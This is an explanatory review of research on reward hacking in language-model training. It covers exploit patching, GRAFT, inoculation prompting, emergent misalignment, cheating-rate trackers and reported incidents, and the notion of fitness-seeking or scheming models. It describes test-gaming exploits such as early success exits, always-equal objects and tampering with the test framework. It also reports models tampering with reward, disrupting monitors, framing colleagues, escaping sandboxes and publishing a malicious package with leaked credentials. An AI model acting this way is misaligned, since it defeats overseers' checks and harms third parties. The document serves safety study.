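These results fit the three-option example, but Lyu and colleagues first had to teach the model the exploits by fine-tuning it on examples. The original model had produced such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and without the fine-tuning, no exploit took hold in 300 updates. None took hold on easy problems either, where honest answers already earned reward most of the time. Blocking one exploit can therefore be enough if the policy hardly ever samples another, or if it can do the task honestly.

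In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly blocked the exploits a model found during training. They built 72 simulated settings with rules, such as airline ticketing and drug patents, and rewarded a 30-billion-parameter model for strategies that scored well under those rules. After each round, their system wrote a patch for every successful loophole, and a strategy that violated any patch earned no reward.

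In five settings, the team continued for 100 rounds. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Some later strategies worked the same way as an earlier one but complied with the wording of the patch, which is very close to what Yudkowsky predicted. In a separate test, multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many known loopholes the model eventually found.

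Parameter updates contributed to this. On settings based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that regulators had later closed. The same model without updates also saw the growing list of patches but found 43%. But the training reward ranked strategies against one another and gave a bonus for beating the best score so far, so it always favored further search. A pass-or-fail task that the model can master honestly would create much less pressure to find the next loophole.

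### Changing the reward instead of banning the exploit

A developer can also redesign the reward so that honest work scores higher than the known exploits. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, Anthropic, October 2026) did this for auditors, which are language models that question other models to uncover hidden problems. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 with two rewards that scored each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other was a pass-or-fail reward applied to investigations of models in which the researchers had planted a hidden behavior.

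During training, the auditors learned to exploit both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or reporting conclusions they had not established. Knowing the right answer for each planted behavior did not prevent this.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This worked better, but they also had to mix in benign models to keep false alarms rare. When every model hides something, an auditor can always report a problem and never be wrong about whether one exists, but if half of the models are benign, that auditor is wrong half the time.

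In the best version, half of the training used benign models. Over three passes through the training data, audit quality rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and the score for avoiding false alarms stayed near 100. The auditor came to rely on controlled experiments, while auditors trained on the earlier rewards became manipulative or pressed models to confess. But three passes are a fairly short test, and longer training could still produce a rarer exploit.

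### Confining what the model learns from exploits

A model penalized by an imperfect monitor can learn exploits that the monitor misses. To avoid this, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, which uses a monitor without letting it change the reward. GRAFT adds two groups of neurons to each layer of a pretrained model and freezes the original parameters. Ordinary rollouts update both groups, while rollouts flagged by the monitor update only the second, at double strength. After training, the developer deletes the second group, which ideally removes everything the model learned about exploits.

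GRAFT also trains the model with the second group of neurons switched off, preferably on tasks that have no exploits, so that the model can work after those neurons are deleted.

The team's largest reinforcement learning experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and an arithmetic game in which the model could tamper with the test or the problem. The monitor detected one kind of exploit. Penalizing that kind eliminated it, but the model ended up using another kind in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference.

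With GRAFT, the full model used the flagged exploit in up to 38% of attempts. After deletion, exploits of all kinds fell to about 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On a version of the game without exploits, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before. When Ward and colleagues let every rollout update both groups and then deleted one, the model still used exploits in about 22% of attempts, so deletion alone does not explain the improvement.

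One explanation is that training with GRAFT still rewards the known exploit. In the three-option example, B never rises much above 4% of attempts as long as training rewards A, because A keeps the average reward high. In the arithmetic game, the other exploits also stayed rare during training. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked in some smaller experiments where the model kept using unflagged exploits throughout training.

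Those experiments used a 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks. GRAFT reduced exploits more than any other method tested, although models trained with penalties often did better on the intended task.

The team also adapted the method to supervised training of a 32-billion-parameter model on records of programming work. Half of the records contained exploits, and the team labeled a fifth of those. When instructions asked for exploits, the model used none on 99 test tasks. With the same instructions, a model trained on perfectly filtered records used exploits on about 30% of the tasks. Without such instructions, most methods had low exploit rates, and the differences between them were unclear. Each method had only one training run.

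GRAFT fails if what the second group learns from flagged exploits doesn't carry over to unflagged ones. It also fails if the full model stops attempting the task honestly, because training then has no honest success to reinforce. Some useful skills may end up in the neurons that the developer deletes. Ward and colleagues chose settings where penalties were known to fail, used simple monitors, and limited their reinforcement learning to tasks with a single response. In a version of the arithmetic game where only half of the prompts allowed exploits, a method that changes the training prompts did as well as GRAFT.

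*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* reports a separate small-scale test that used a direction in the network's internal activity to select which updates to confine. A direction meant to separate exploits from honest solutions reduced exploits from 32% to zero, but so did one that separated vampires from werewolves. The method's success in this test evidently did not depend on recognizing exploits, which is a further reason for caution.

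### Removing exploits from the training tasks

Repairing a task so that an exploit no longer works removes the need to penalize it. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a run in which a model copied from exposed reference solutions in 12% of its attempts at one family of programming tasks, and in 43% of the attempts that earned reward. The team removed the leaks it had found and protected the test files from tampering.

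A company with many training environments has to find their flaws before it can fix them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. People had to review every environment that its automated monitors flagged, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. This backlog affected the whole system, whereas the February rollback had dealt with two behaviors in one run.

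During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass certification before returning to training. Even so, it later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Other flaws went undetected.

Incomplete repairs can still make an exploit much rarer. Suppose the exploit earns a reward of 1 in flawed environments and 0 in repaired ones, while honest work earns 0.5 in both. If 10% of environments are still flawed and the policy can't tell which, the exploit earns 0.1 on average, less than honest work, so training reduces its use. But if the policy can recognize the flawed environments from the text of the task, it can learn to use the exploit only there.

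### Patching a maximizer and patching a training run

Arbital's patch problem arises when the designer cannot fully specify what counts as a good outcome. Chess has too many positions for anyone to list, but winning is exactly defined, so designers of chess programs don't face an endless series of patches. Training with a reliable and complete check, if one exists for the task, also avoids this problem. But most patches block particular exploits of an imperfect check.

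The problem can occur even if the policy doesn't have reward as a goal. Arbital describes a crude chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid this, the program may move the queen to the left edge for the same strange reasons. A trained policy could similarly switch to a variant of a blocked exploit because the same habit produces both.

An ideal maximizer avoids only what its penalty covers, but because a network's parameters are shared, penalizing one exploit can also make similar exploits less likely, even if nobody has listed them. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether a system could infer the remaining restrictions from enough examples. Liu and colleagues' 100-round runs suggest that written patches and zero rewards are not enough to teach a system those restrictions when the reward keeps favoring new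 strategies.

Training also helps the developer because it can move to another exploit only if that exploit already appears in the policy's rollouts or becomes likely enough to appear. By measuring exposure before training, Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted which exploit would win in three of their four runs with a blocked exploit, though only one of those three winners was a replacement. A developer can also return to an earlier copy of the model, as Anthropic did in February. The AI in Arbital's story eventually becomes capable enough to stop its programmers from editing it, but a policy that exploits a grader out of habit has no reason to resist being edited.

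An ideal maximizer would switch to the next exploit as soon as a patch took effect, but training responds more slowly, which can make the patch look more successful than it is. In the three-option example with an early penalty, a developer who checked at time 5 would find honest solutions in 92% of attempts and B in 8%. By time 15, B would account for 82% of attempts.

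## Do exploits stay in the situations where they were learned?

An ideal maximizer has one objective, so a new setting only gives it new options to rank. A trained policy carries whatever its updates strengthened into the new setting. Suppose a model earns reward on programming tasks by writing a command that ends the program before the tests run. It may have learned only a narrow habit of writing that command in that kind of task. It may have learned a general approach to graded work, such as looking for an easy way to satisfy the checker. Or it may have come to treat itself as the kind of AI that breaks rules.

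All of these can produce the same rollouts during training, so the reward cannot determine which one develops. They lead to different behavior only in other situations. A narrow habit has no effect once the task changes. A general approach should appear wherever there is a score to earn, but not in ordinary conversation. A model with a changed self-image might lie or do damage even where it has nothing to gain.

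Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that follows training on a narrow task. In the original experiment (Betley et al., 2025), models trained to imitate insecure code began to give malicious advice and claim that humans should be enslaved. The training involved no reward, so the experiment did not show whether exploits learned through reinforcement learning spread in the same way.

### From flattery to reward tampering

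An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), did use rewards. Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first task rewarded it for echoing the user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own training code, which it had not encountered in training. In 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, the model edited the code to raise its reward, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done.

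A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. A true rate of 0.003% would have given it a 95% chance of tampering at least once, so training in cheating probably raised the rate at least 45-fold, to 0.14%. Even that rate could matter if training continued where tampering was possible, because a thousand rollouts would have a 75% chance of including at least one attempt for the updates to reinforce.

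Later training the model not to flatter greatly reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, which suggests that the two behaviors were linked but distinct. Adding general harmlessness training made no significant difference. The setup was artificial, however. The researchers had told the model that it was in training, given it a private scratchpad for making plans, and deliberately rewarded dishonesty.

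### Cheating that spread to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a more realistic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used coding environments from the company's real training runs. Before the reinforcement learning, the team trained a model on synthetic news articles, blog posts and other documents that described exploits. In another version, the prompt described the exploits instead. Without these descriptions, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the exploits.

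*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the three exploits. One ends the program with a success code before any test runs. Another returns an object that counts as equal to everything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. The third changes the testing software to record failures as passes.

After the model learned to use the exploits, misalignment rose on all six of the study's tests. Some tests consisted of questions about the model's goals, AI alignment or the open-ended topics from Betley and colleagues' experiment. In others, the model could disrupt a monitor, frame a colleague or accept an offer to copy itself out of its developer's control. The documents alone had not raised the misalignment score, which suggests that the rewarded cheating caused the increase.

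The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when researchers asked the model to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. A narrow habit of ending programs early would not explain this.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies: preventing the cheating, making safety training more diverse, or telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. Standard training on human feedback only partly worked. The Decoder reports that the model then behaved well in chat, where it had learned to do so, but remained misaligned when programming.

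### Inoculation prompting

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to permit the cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training prompt asking the model to hack whenever it could, saying this would help them understand their environments. The model hacked as much as before but was no more likely to commit sabotage or other misaligned acts than a model that had never learned to hack.

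The exploits and the rewards were the same with and without the extra line, so the reward alone cannot explain how the behavior spread. One explanation is a form of trait hitchhiking. If a model takes hacking to be forbidden, every rewarded hack is also an example of breaking a rule, and training on it can make the model break rules more often in general. If the prompt asks for hacking, the same hack is an example of following instructions. The Decoder's headline reports that strict instructions against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely, which fits this explanation.

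Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method in supervised fine-tuning in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one case, the example programs worked only on the tests provided, so the team changed the training prompts to request programs that would fail on other inputs. Anthropic explains that researchers test the model with unmodified prompts. Across four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behavior without losing much of the intended skill. Instructions worked better during training if they drew out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training.

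The size of the updates may explain this last result. In supervised training, an example raises the logit of a behavior in proportion to one minus the behavior's current probability. Suppose 5% of the programs a model writes under an ordinary prompt work only on the given tests, and 80% do when the prompt asks for such programs. Each example's update is then proportional to 0.95 under the ordinary prompt but only 0.20 with the request, because the request already makes the behavior likely.

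Inoculation does not remove the behavior completely. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code while instructing them to be malicious and evil. The models behaved normally under a default prompt, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought out broad misalignment. Telling them they wrote insecure code, or even secure code, also brought it out to some degree. The training had tied the misbehavior to certain prompts, and a user could accidentally write a similar one.

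### Eighty hackable environments

MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had learned about its exploits from documents or prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic described training an Opus-class model on 80 real environments with unintended flaws. Models had exploited some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the others exploitable.

The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take potentially harmful actions to get them. In simulated tests, it broke out of the isolated environment meant to contain it and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task.

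Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as much. The earlier version is the better comparison because the two versions differ only in this training. The public models had also gone through other training, and Anthropic found that alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking. So their better behavior is weaker evidence that Anthropic's repairs to its environments worked.

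The experiment shows that a large amount of rewarded cheating can cause serious misbehavior in new settings, but not how much misbehavior a normal training run would cause. All 80 environments in the experiment were exploitable, whereas the April review flagged only a little over 10% of the environments in use. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the model did not attack anything real.

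Most of the reported misbehavior helped the model complete a task or please a grader. That looks more like a general approach to graded work than a malicious character, although it doesn't show whether the model was tracking the grader itself. Anthropic does not consider cheating in training the only cause of misalignment.

### Cheating without wider misalignment

Two groups outside Anthropic tried similar training on models with publicly available weights and found much less misalignment. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They gave the models no documents about exploits. The models found exploits on their own in varied coding environments, helped by a curriculum that encouraged exploration.

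Both models came to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it looked for an exploit. One environment used a different kind of test for each task so that no single exploit would work on all of them. The models found one anyway by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

The cheating also spread to new tasks, but unevenly. On several tests of cheating not included in training, such as a chess game against a strong program, the models cheated more often than before and succeeded more often. In one new environment that timed long calculations, a model did the calculations in advance and reused the results. But in a maze task, the models rarely searched for the file containing the reward function, even though they exploited it when they found it. They often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped.

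Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training gave the models a set of exploits and a slight tendency to use them. A general drive for reward should have produced more even gains wherever a score was easy to game. But they used a small length penalty in training, which may have discouraged long searches for exploits.

The trained models showed almost no misbehavior in tests where there was no score to earn. Misbehavior stayed near zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training. Betley and colleagues' questions also elicited essentially no misbehavior, and an automated audit of GPT-OSS found no significant difference between the trained and untrained versions.

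Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to cause emergent misalignment by reversing the inoculation. Partway through training, they began telling the models that reward hacking was terrible and that they must never do it. If rewarded disobedience spreads, this should have made the models more misaligned. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, but after about 50 updates, behavior on the misalignment tests had hardly changed. The models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning. They may have learned to ignore one piece of text, which would be another narrow habit.

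### An open reproduction

Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, followed MacDiarmid and colleagues' procedure more closely. They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion, on difficult programming problems that allowed the same three exploits. Some runs described the exploits in the prompt and told the model not to use them. Other runs used about 70,000 synthetic documents.

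All four models learned to cheat in most runs with the prompt. With the documents alone, only the Olmo models did. Their rates of misaligned behavior after training on the documents and then on the exploitable problems were as follows, with two runs for each model:

| Model | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Questions about alignment | Betley and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
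| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Most of the misalignment comes from the test about framing a colleague, and even there the rate varies greatly between two runs of the same model. A general change of character should have affected the other tests more.

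Golechha and colleagues also trained control models on the same problems with the exploits disabled. The 32-billion-parameter model trained with the exploits enabled had a significantly higher overall misalignment score than its control. The increase was less certain for the smaller model, because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. Without the controls, some of this drift would have looked like an effect of the exploits.

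Golechha and colleagues scored misalignment more strictly than Anthropic did. The original graders sometimes counted gibberish or philosophical discussion as misalignment when grading small models, so they were replaced with a single grader that checked for clear ill intent. Golechha and colleagues also left two of the six tests out of their results. One of these required a model to decode a simple cipher before it could misbehave, which most open models could not do.

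Inoculation prompting gave no clear benefit in this reproduction. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six prompts, some permitting or requesting hacking and others discouraging it. The model learned to cheat with all of them, and inoculation prompts produced the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor. These runs showed little misalignment to prevent, so they are a weak test of the method.

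### Why the results differ

The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. Both open studies trained GPT-OSS 120b, and both found little misalignment in it after it learned to cheat. In one set of runs that combined the documents with the prompt, its overall misalignment score fell. Golechha and colleagues found misalignment mostly in the Olmo models, which Yudelson and Ivanov did not use.

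Model families also differed in experiments on other exploits. After EleutherAI fine-tuned models on one set of exploits, GPT-OSS models became more likely to use exploits outside that set whether or not they were told to hack, while Qwen models did so only when told to.

But the models that Yudelson and Ivanov used can develop emergent misalignment, since both became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate insecure code. Imitation may change a model more than reinforcement learning does because it can force the model to produce text that it would almost never have sampled.

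The synthetic documents are another possible explanation. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that they may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps that of a malicious character. This is plausible, since Hu and colleagues had already shown that documents about cheating can change how often a model cheats. In the open reproduction, the documents alone raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b before any reinforcement learning.

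MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such rise from documents alone. They tested several mixtures of the documents with ordinary pretraining text, while most of the reproduction's runs used undiluted documents, which may have had a stronger effect. But the documents can't be the whole explanation, because some misalignment also appeared in runs without them. After one run in which only the prompt described the exploits, Olmo 32B framed a colleague 27% of the time.

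Training on a greater variety of exploits could make a model either more or less likely to generalize from them. Golechha and colleagues suspect that three exploits are so easy to memorize that a model learns them as isolated tricks. More variety might force it to learn a general way of seeking reward, which could affect its character. Yudelson and Ivanov's training had more variety but produced less misalignment. They suggest that a model with many exploits to learn may acquire a set of tricks, while a model that repeats a few may come to see itself as a cheater. They somewhat doubt this explanation themselves, because Anthropic's environments were probably at least as diverse as theirs.

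Claude may also have a stronger self-image to change than open models do. Golechha and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as a shift from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Many open models have trouble even giving their own names, and training them to have a consistent character before the reinforcement learning would test this idea.

The KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point, may have hidden or reduced some misalignment in the reproduction. With a higher penalty, the models more often cheated while describing an honest attempt in their written reasoning, and they seemed to show less misalignment. The team did not repeat this comparison enough to be sure. The penalty cannot explain Yudelson and Ivanov's result, because they did not use one.

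Their training may also have been too short or poorly tuned, especially for Kimi, and almost all of it involved software. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. There is stronger evidence that cheating spreads to similar graded tasks than that it reliably changes a model's character. Cheating spread to similar tasks even in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments.

### Good behavior can spread too

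If training on one kind of task can change a model's general character, it should also be able to improve it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations that called for 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 domains. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run.

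The resulting model did better in 44 of 53 independent tests than a model trained only on standard data with the same amount of compute. Across all 53 tests, the average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant in 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse in three. The tests covered deception, reward hacking and other behavior that the new conversations did not directly train.

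In a stricter version, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including one for reward hacking in code. Only 5% of the training differed between this model and its baseline, so the health conversations probably caused the improvement. This result also suggests that exploitable environments could affect a model's wider behavior even if they make up a small share of its training. However, the conversations rewarded good traits directly, while an exploitable environment rewards misbehavior only if the model finds the exploit.

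The team also tried to undo the improvement by training models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with the 15 traits still scored higher on alignment tests than the baseline, and its scores fell less. If this holds more generally, the same exploit could spread less to other situations in a model that has already learned good habits.

Other data from the paper suggest that general character explains only part of a model's behavior. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between scores on different alignment tests was only about 0.11. This is higher than chance would produce, but low enough that much of a model's behavior could come from habits specific to particular situations.

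### Tracing real incidents back to training

Controlled experiments can compare models trained with and without exploitable tasks. When a finished model misbehaves, investigators have to work backwards from its behavior. Anthropic did this for three incidents it reported in July 2026, in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. In all four, a configuration error left the test connected to the internet.

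In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic then restarted the model from points in this record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic identified two failings across the incidents: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, meaning interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

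These failings resemble the behavior of the model trained on 80 hackable environments. In August, Anthropic had suspected that flawed training environments contributed to the incidents. It later investigated the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Transcripts from reinforcement learning contained some biased reasoning, but it did not become more frequent as training went on, which is evidence against those runs having directly rewarded it.

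But a steady rate doesn't rule out training as the cause, because an earlier stage could have established the habit before those runs. The result is also weak evidence about recklessness, which exploitable environments could encourage separately. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on a new test, which shows that training can reduce the problem, whatever caused it.

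In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not apply to real systems.

None of the models pursued goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The incidents therefore look more like a harmful approach to completing tasks than like the broad change of character in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study.

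The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) investigated a separate incident in its own testing. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The difference could come from training, but the models differ in too many ways to tell from this incident which part of training, if any, was responsible.

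### What cheating rates can show

Incidents are rare and hard to compare, so some organizations measure cheating across many tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all the institute's capability tests. In December, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

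Cheating rates differ greatly between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

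Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, so models from the same company can differ almost eightfold. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the low rates are unlikely to come from training on them. The rates fit the idea that better training environments reduce cheating, but they can't establish it because the models also differ in pretraining, safety training and ability. The tracker does not compare versions of one model trained with and without exploitable tasks.

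Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly, to include not only tampering with a scorer but also crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent could do this out of carelessness, without having learned an exploit.

Cheating can also increase with no change to a model's parameters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's submission. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

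The effect carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when no teammates' work was shown, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. No training took place between the two problems, so the earlier example must have influenced the agents through the text they had read. Training may have made the models easy to influence in this way, but a sudden rise in cheating among deployed agents is not by itself evidence that new training caused it. A low cheating rate among agents tested alone may also be a poor guide to how they behave in a group.

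## Can training produce a model that pursues reward itself?

In most of the cases so far, the training process searched for exploits. A reward-seeking model would do much of that searching itself, by working out what its grader is likely to reward and looking for a way to achieve it, even on a new task and with no further updates.

Much of the classical argument would apply to a model that pursues reward itself. Such a model could plan an exploit that takes many steps, whereas a policy that doesn't plan has to happen on every step by chance. If a developer blocked one exploit, the model could switch to another as soon as it noticed, without training first having to amplify the new one. How extreme the results became would still depend on how hard the model searched, since some reward-seekers might look for the highest possible score while others might settle for anything somewhat better than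 usual.

### What reward selects for

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes a way to predict when training will produce a model that pursues reward itself. It focuses on cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that affect its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions expected to bring about a particular result.

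Their main example is an agent that learns programming by reinforcement learning. Its actions affect how many tests it passes and how a reward model rates its work, which together determine its reward. The reward determines which patterns will have influence after the model is released, and that influence may have further consequences, such as long-term power. A model can be motivated to pursue any step in this chain, and three kinds of model can earn the maximum reward.

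A fitness-seeker wants influence over the released model's behavior, or a close cause of that influence, such as reward. A schemer has a long-term goal that such influence would serve, so it scores well in training in order to gain power later. A kludge is a mixture of narrower motivations and habits that together cover everything training rewards. Examples include passing tests in programming and sounding agreeable in chat. The three can behave identically during training but very differently afterwards.

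Whether a motivation earns reward can depend on the model's abilities. Suppose a model is motivated to raise the reward number in a log file. As long as it can do this only by passing tests, the motivation earns real reward and training strengthens it. If the model learns to edit the log, it can raise the number without affecting the reward used for updates, and training no longer favors the motivation.

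Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference. Reward is the evidence that updates a prior, and the prior is everything else that makes a motivation likely. Pretraining is one such influence, because a model may finish reinforcement learning without ever trying an exploit that would have been rewarded. Simplicity may favor a single goal over a large collection of habits, while speed may favor habits because they need no reasoning about reward. There are also many more long-term goals that could produce a schemer than kinds of fitness-seeker. But a schemer's reasons for wanting reward never change what it does in training, so they may disappear and leave a model that simply wants reward.

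The variety of training also matters. A kludge of habits can do well if developers use only a handful of reward functions. But in an unfamiliar environment, a model has no suitable habit yet, so a general motivation to score well has an advantage.

These considerations support different conclusions, and nobody has measured how strong each one is. The behavioral selection model is therefore more useful for organizing the possibilities than for predicting which one will occur. It also treats selection as a fixed process, although an early penalty might stop a policy from ever trying a subtler version of the same exploit.

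A larger omission is reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own goals and revises them. A commenter objected that reflection would be one of the main influences on powerful AIs' motivations. Mallen later agreed that the model leaves it out and that it might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Mallen also expects culture to matter, as it does for people, once AIs can share memories and keep their goals stable over long periods.

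### Fitness-seekers

*Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, Redwood Research, 2026) argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related goals equally seriously. The most familiar is high reward on the current episode, meaning a set of actions that share a reward.

A model might instead care only about the return on its current action. Return is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later rewards usually counting for less:

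G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a task has three steps with rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and γ is 1. The first two actions each have a return of 1, but the third has a return of 0 because the reward came before it. If the only reward comes at the end, as is standard for language models, all three actions have the same return. A model that seeks return on the action then behaves just like one that seeks reward on the episode.

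A third kind of fitness-seeker pursues influence in deployment and will give up reward to get it. Such a model would behave well whenever bad behavior might lead developers to replace it.

The period over which a model seeks reward affects which extreme solutions are worth pursuing. If a model gets its reward right after writing one program, a plan that takes months to work brings no extra reward. If the model treats its entire deployment as one episode, taking control of the reward system or of the people who run it could become the highest-scoring plan. A model that seeks reward only for its current action has the fewest such plans available, because taking over with a single action would be nearly impossible, although the model might still cooperate across actions.

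Mallen proposes "honest tests" to detect reward-seekers. Developers give the model real control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container, and truthfully tell it what they are doing. In theory, a model that wants only reward on the current episode would set its reward to the maximum, even though this reveals its motivation. A model that wants influence in deployment would decline, because the developers would probably not release a model that had maximized its reward.

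The test works only if the model believes the offer. If developers penalize a reward-seeker for taking the offer, it might learn to distrust such offers. Repeatedly discarding models that fail could also select for influence-seekers and schemers, which pass the test. This resembles the blocked exploits discussed earlier, except that discarding models selects among motivations.

### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

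The argument about variety is easier to examine in numbers. The toy model of reward-seeking mentioned earlier, which dates from March 2026, divides the attempts in each environment into those that reason about reward and those that don't. The average reward is then

q × S + (1 − q) × L

where q is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S is the average reward of such attempts, and L is the average reward of the others. The difference S − L is the skill gap. Training can change all three quantities, and each has its own learnability, meaning how quickly it responds to training.

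Under plain gradient ascent with a learnability of 1, reward-seeking spreads according to the same equation as an exploit, with the skill gap in place of D:

dq/dt = (S − L) q²(1 − q)²

But the gap changes during training. At first, almost no attempts are reward-seeking, so the model mainly practices ordinary methods and L rises. If L overtakes S while reward-seeking is still rare, training begins to suppress reward-seeking. If reward-seeking becomes common before then, the model practices reward-seeking instead, S rises, and ordinary methods stop improving.

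Variety matters because some of what a model learns in one environment can transfer to others. Suppose reward-seeking attempts initially earn 0.4 more reward than ordinary ones, and ordinary skill steadily closes this gap over 10 units of time in a single environment. Added up over that time, the lead of reward-seeking is 0.4 × 10 / 2 = 2. If training is instead split equally among N environments and ordinary skills don't transfer at all, closing the gaps takes N times as long, because each environment gets only 1/N of the updates. If the habit of reward-seeking also transfers perfectly, every update strengthens it, and its total lead becomes 2N.

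With these numbers, reward-seeking needs the following starting rates to reach 50% before ordinary skill catches up:

| Environments | Starting rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |

With ten times as many environments, reward-seeking can start roughly ten times rarer and still win. Under replicator dynamics, the number of environments would matter far more. Ten would be enough for reward-seeking to win from a starting rate of two in a billion, although a real run would probably never sample a habit that rare.

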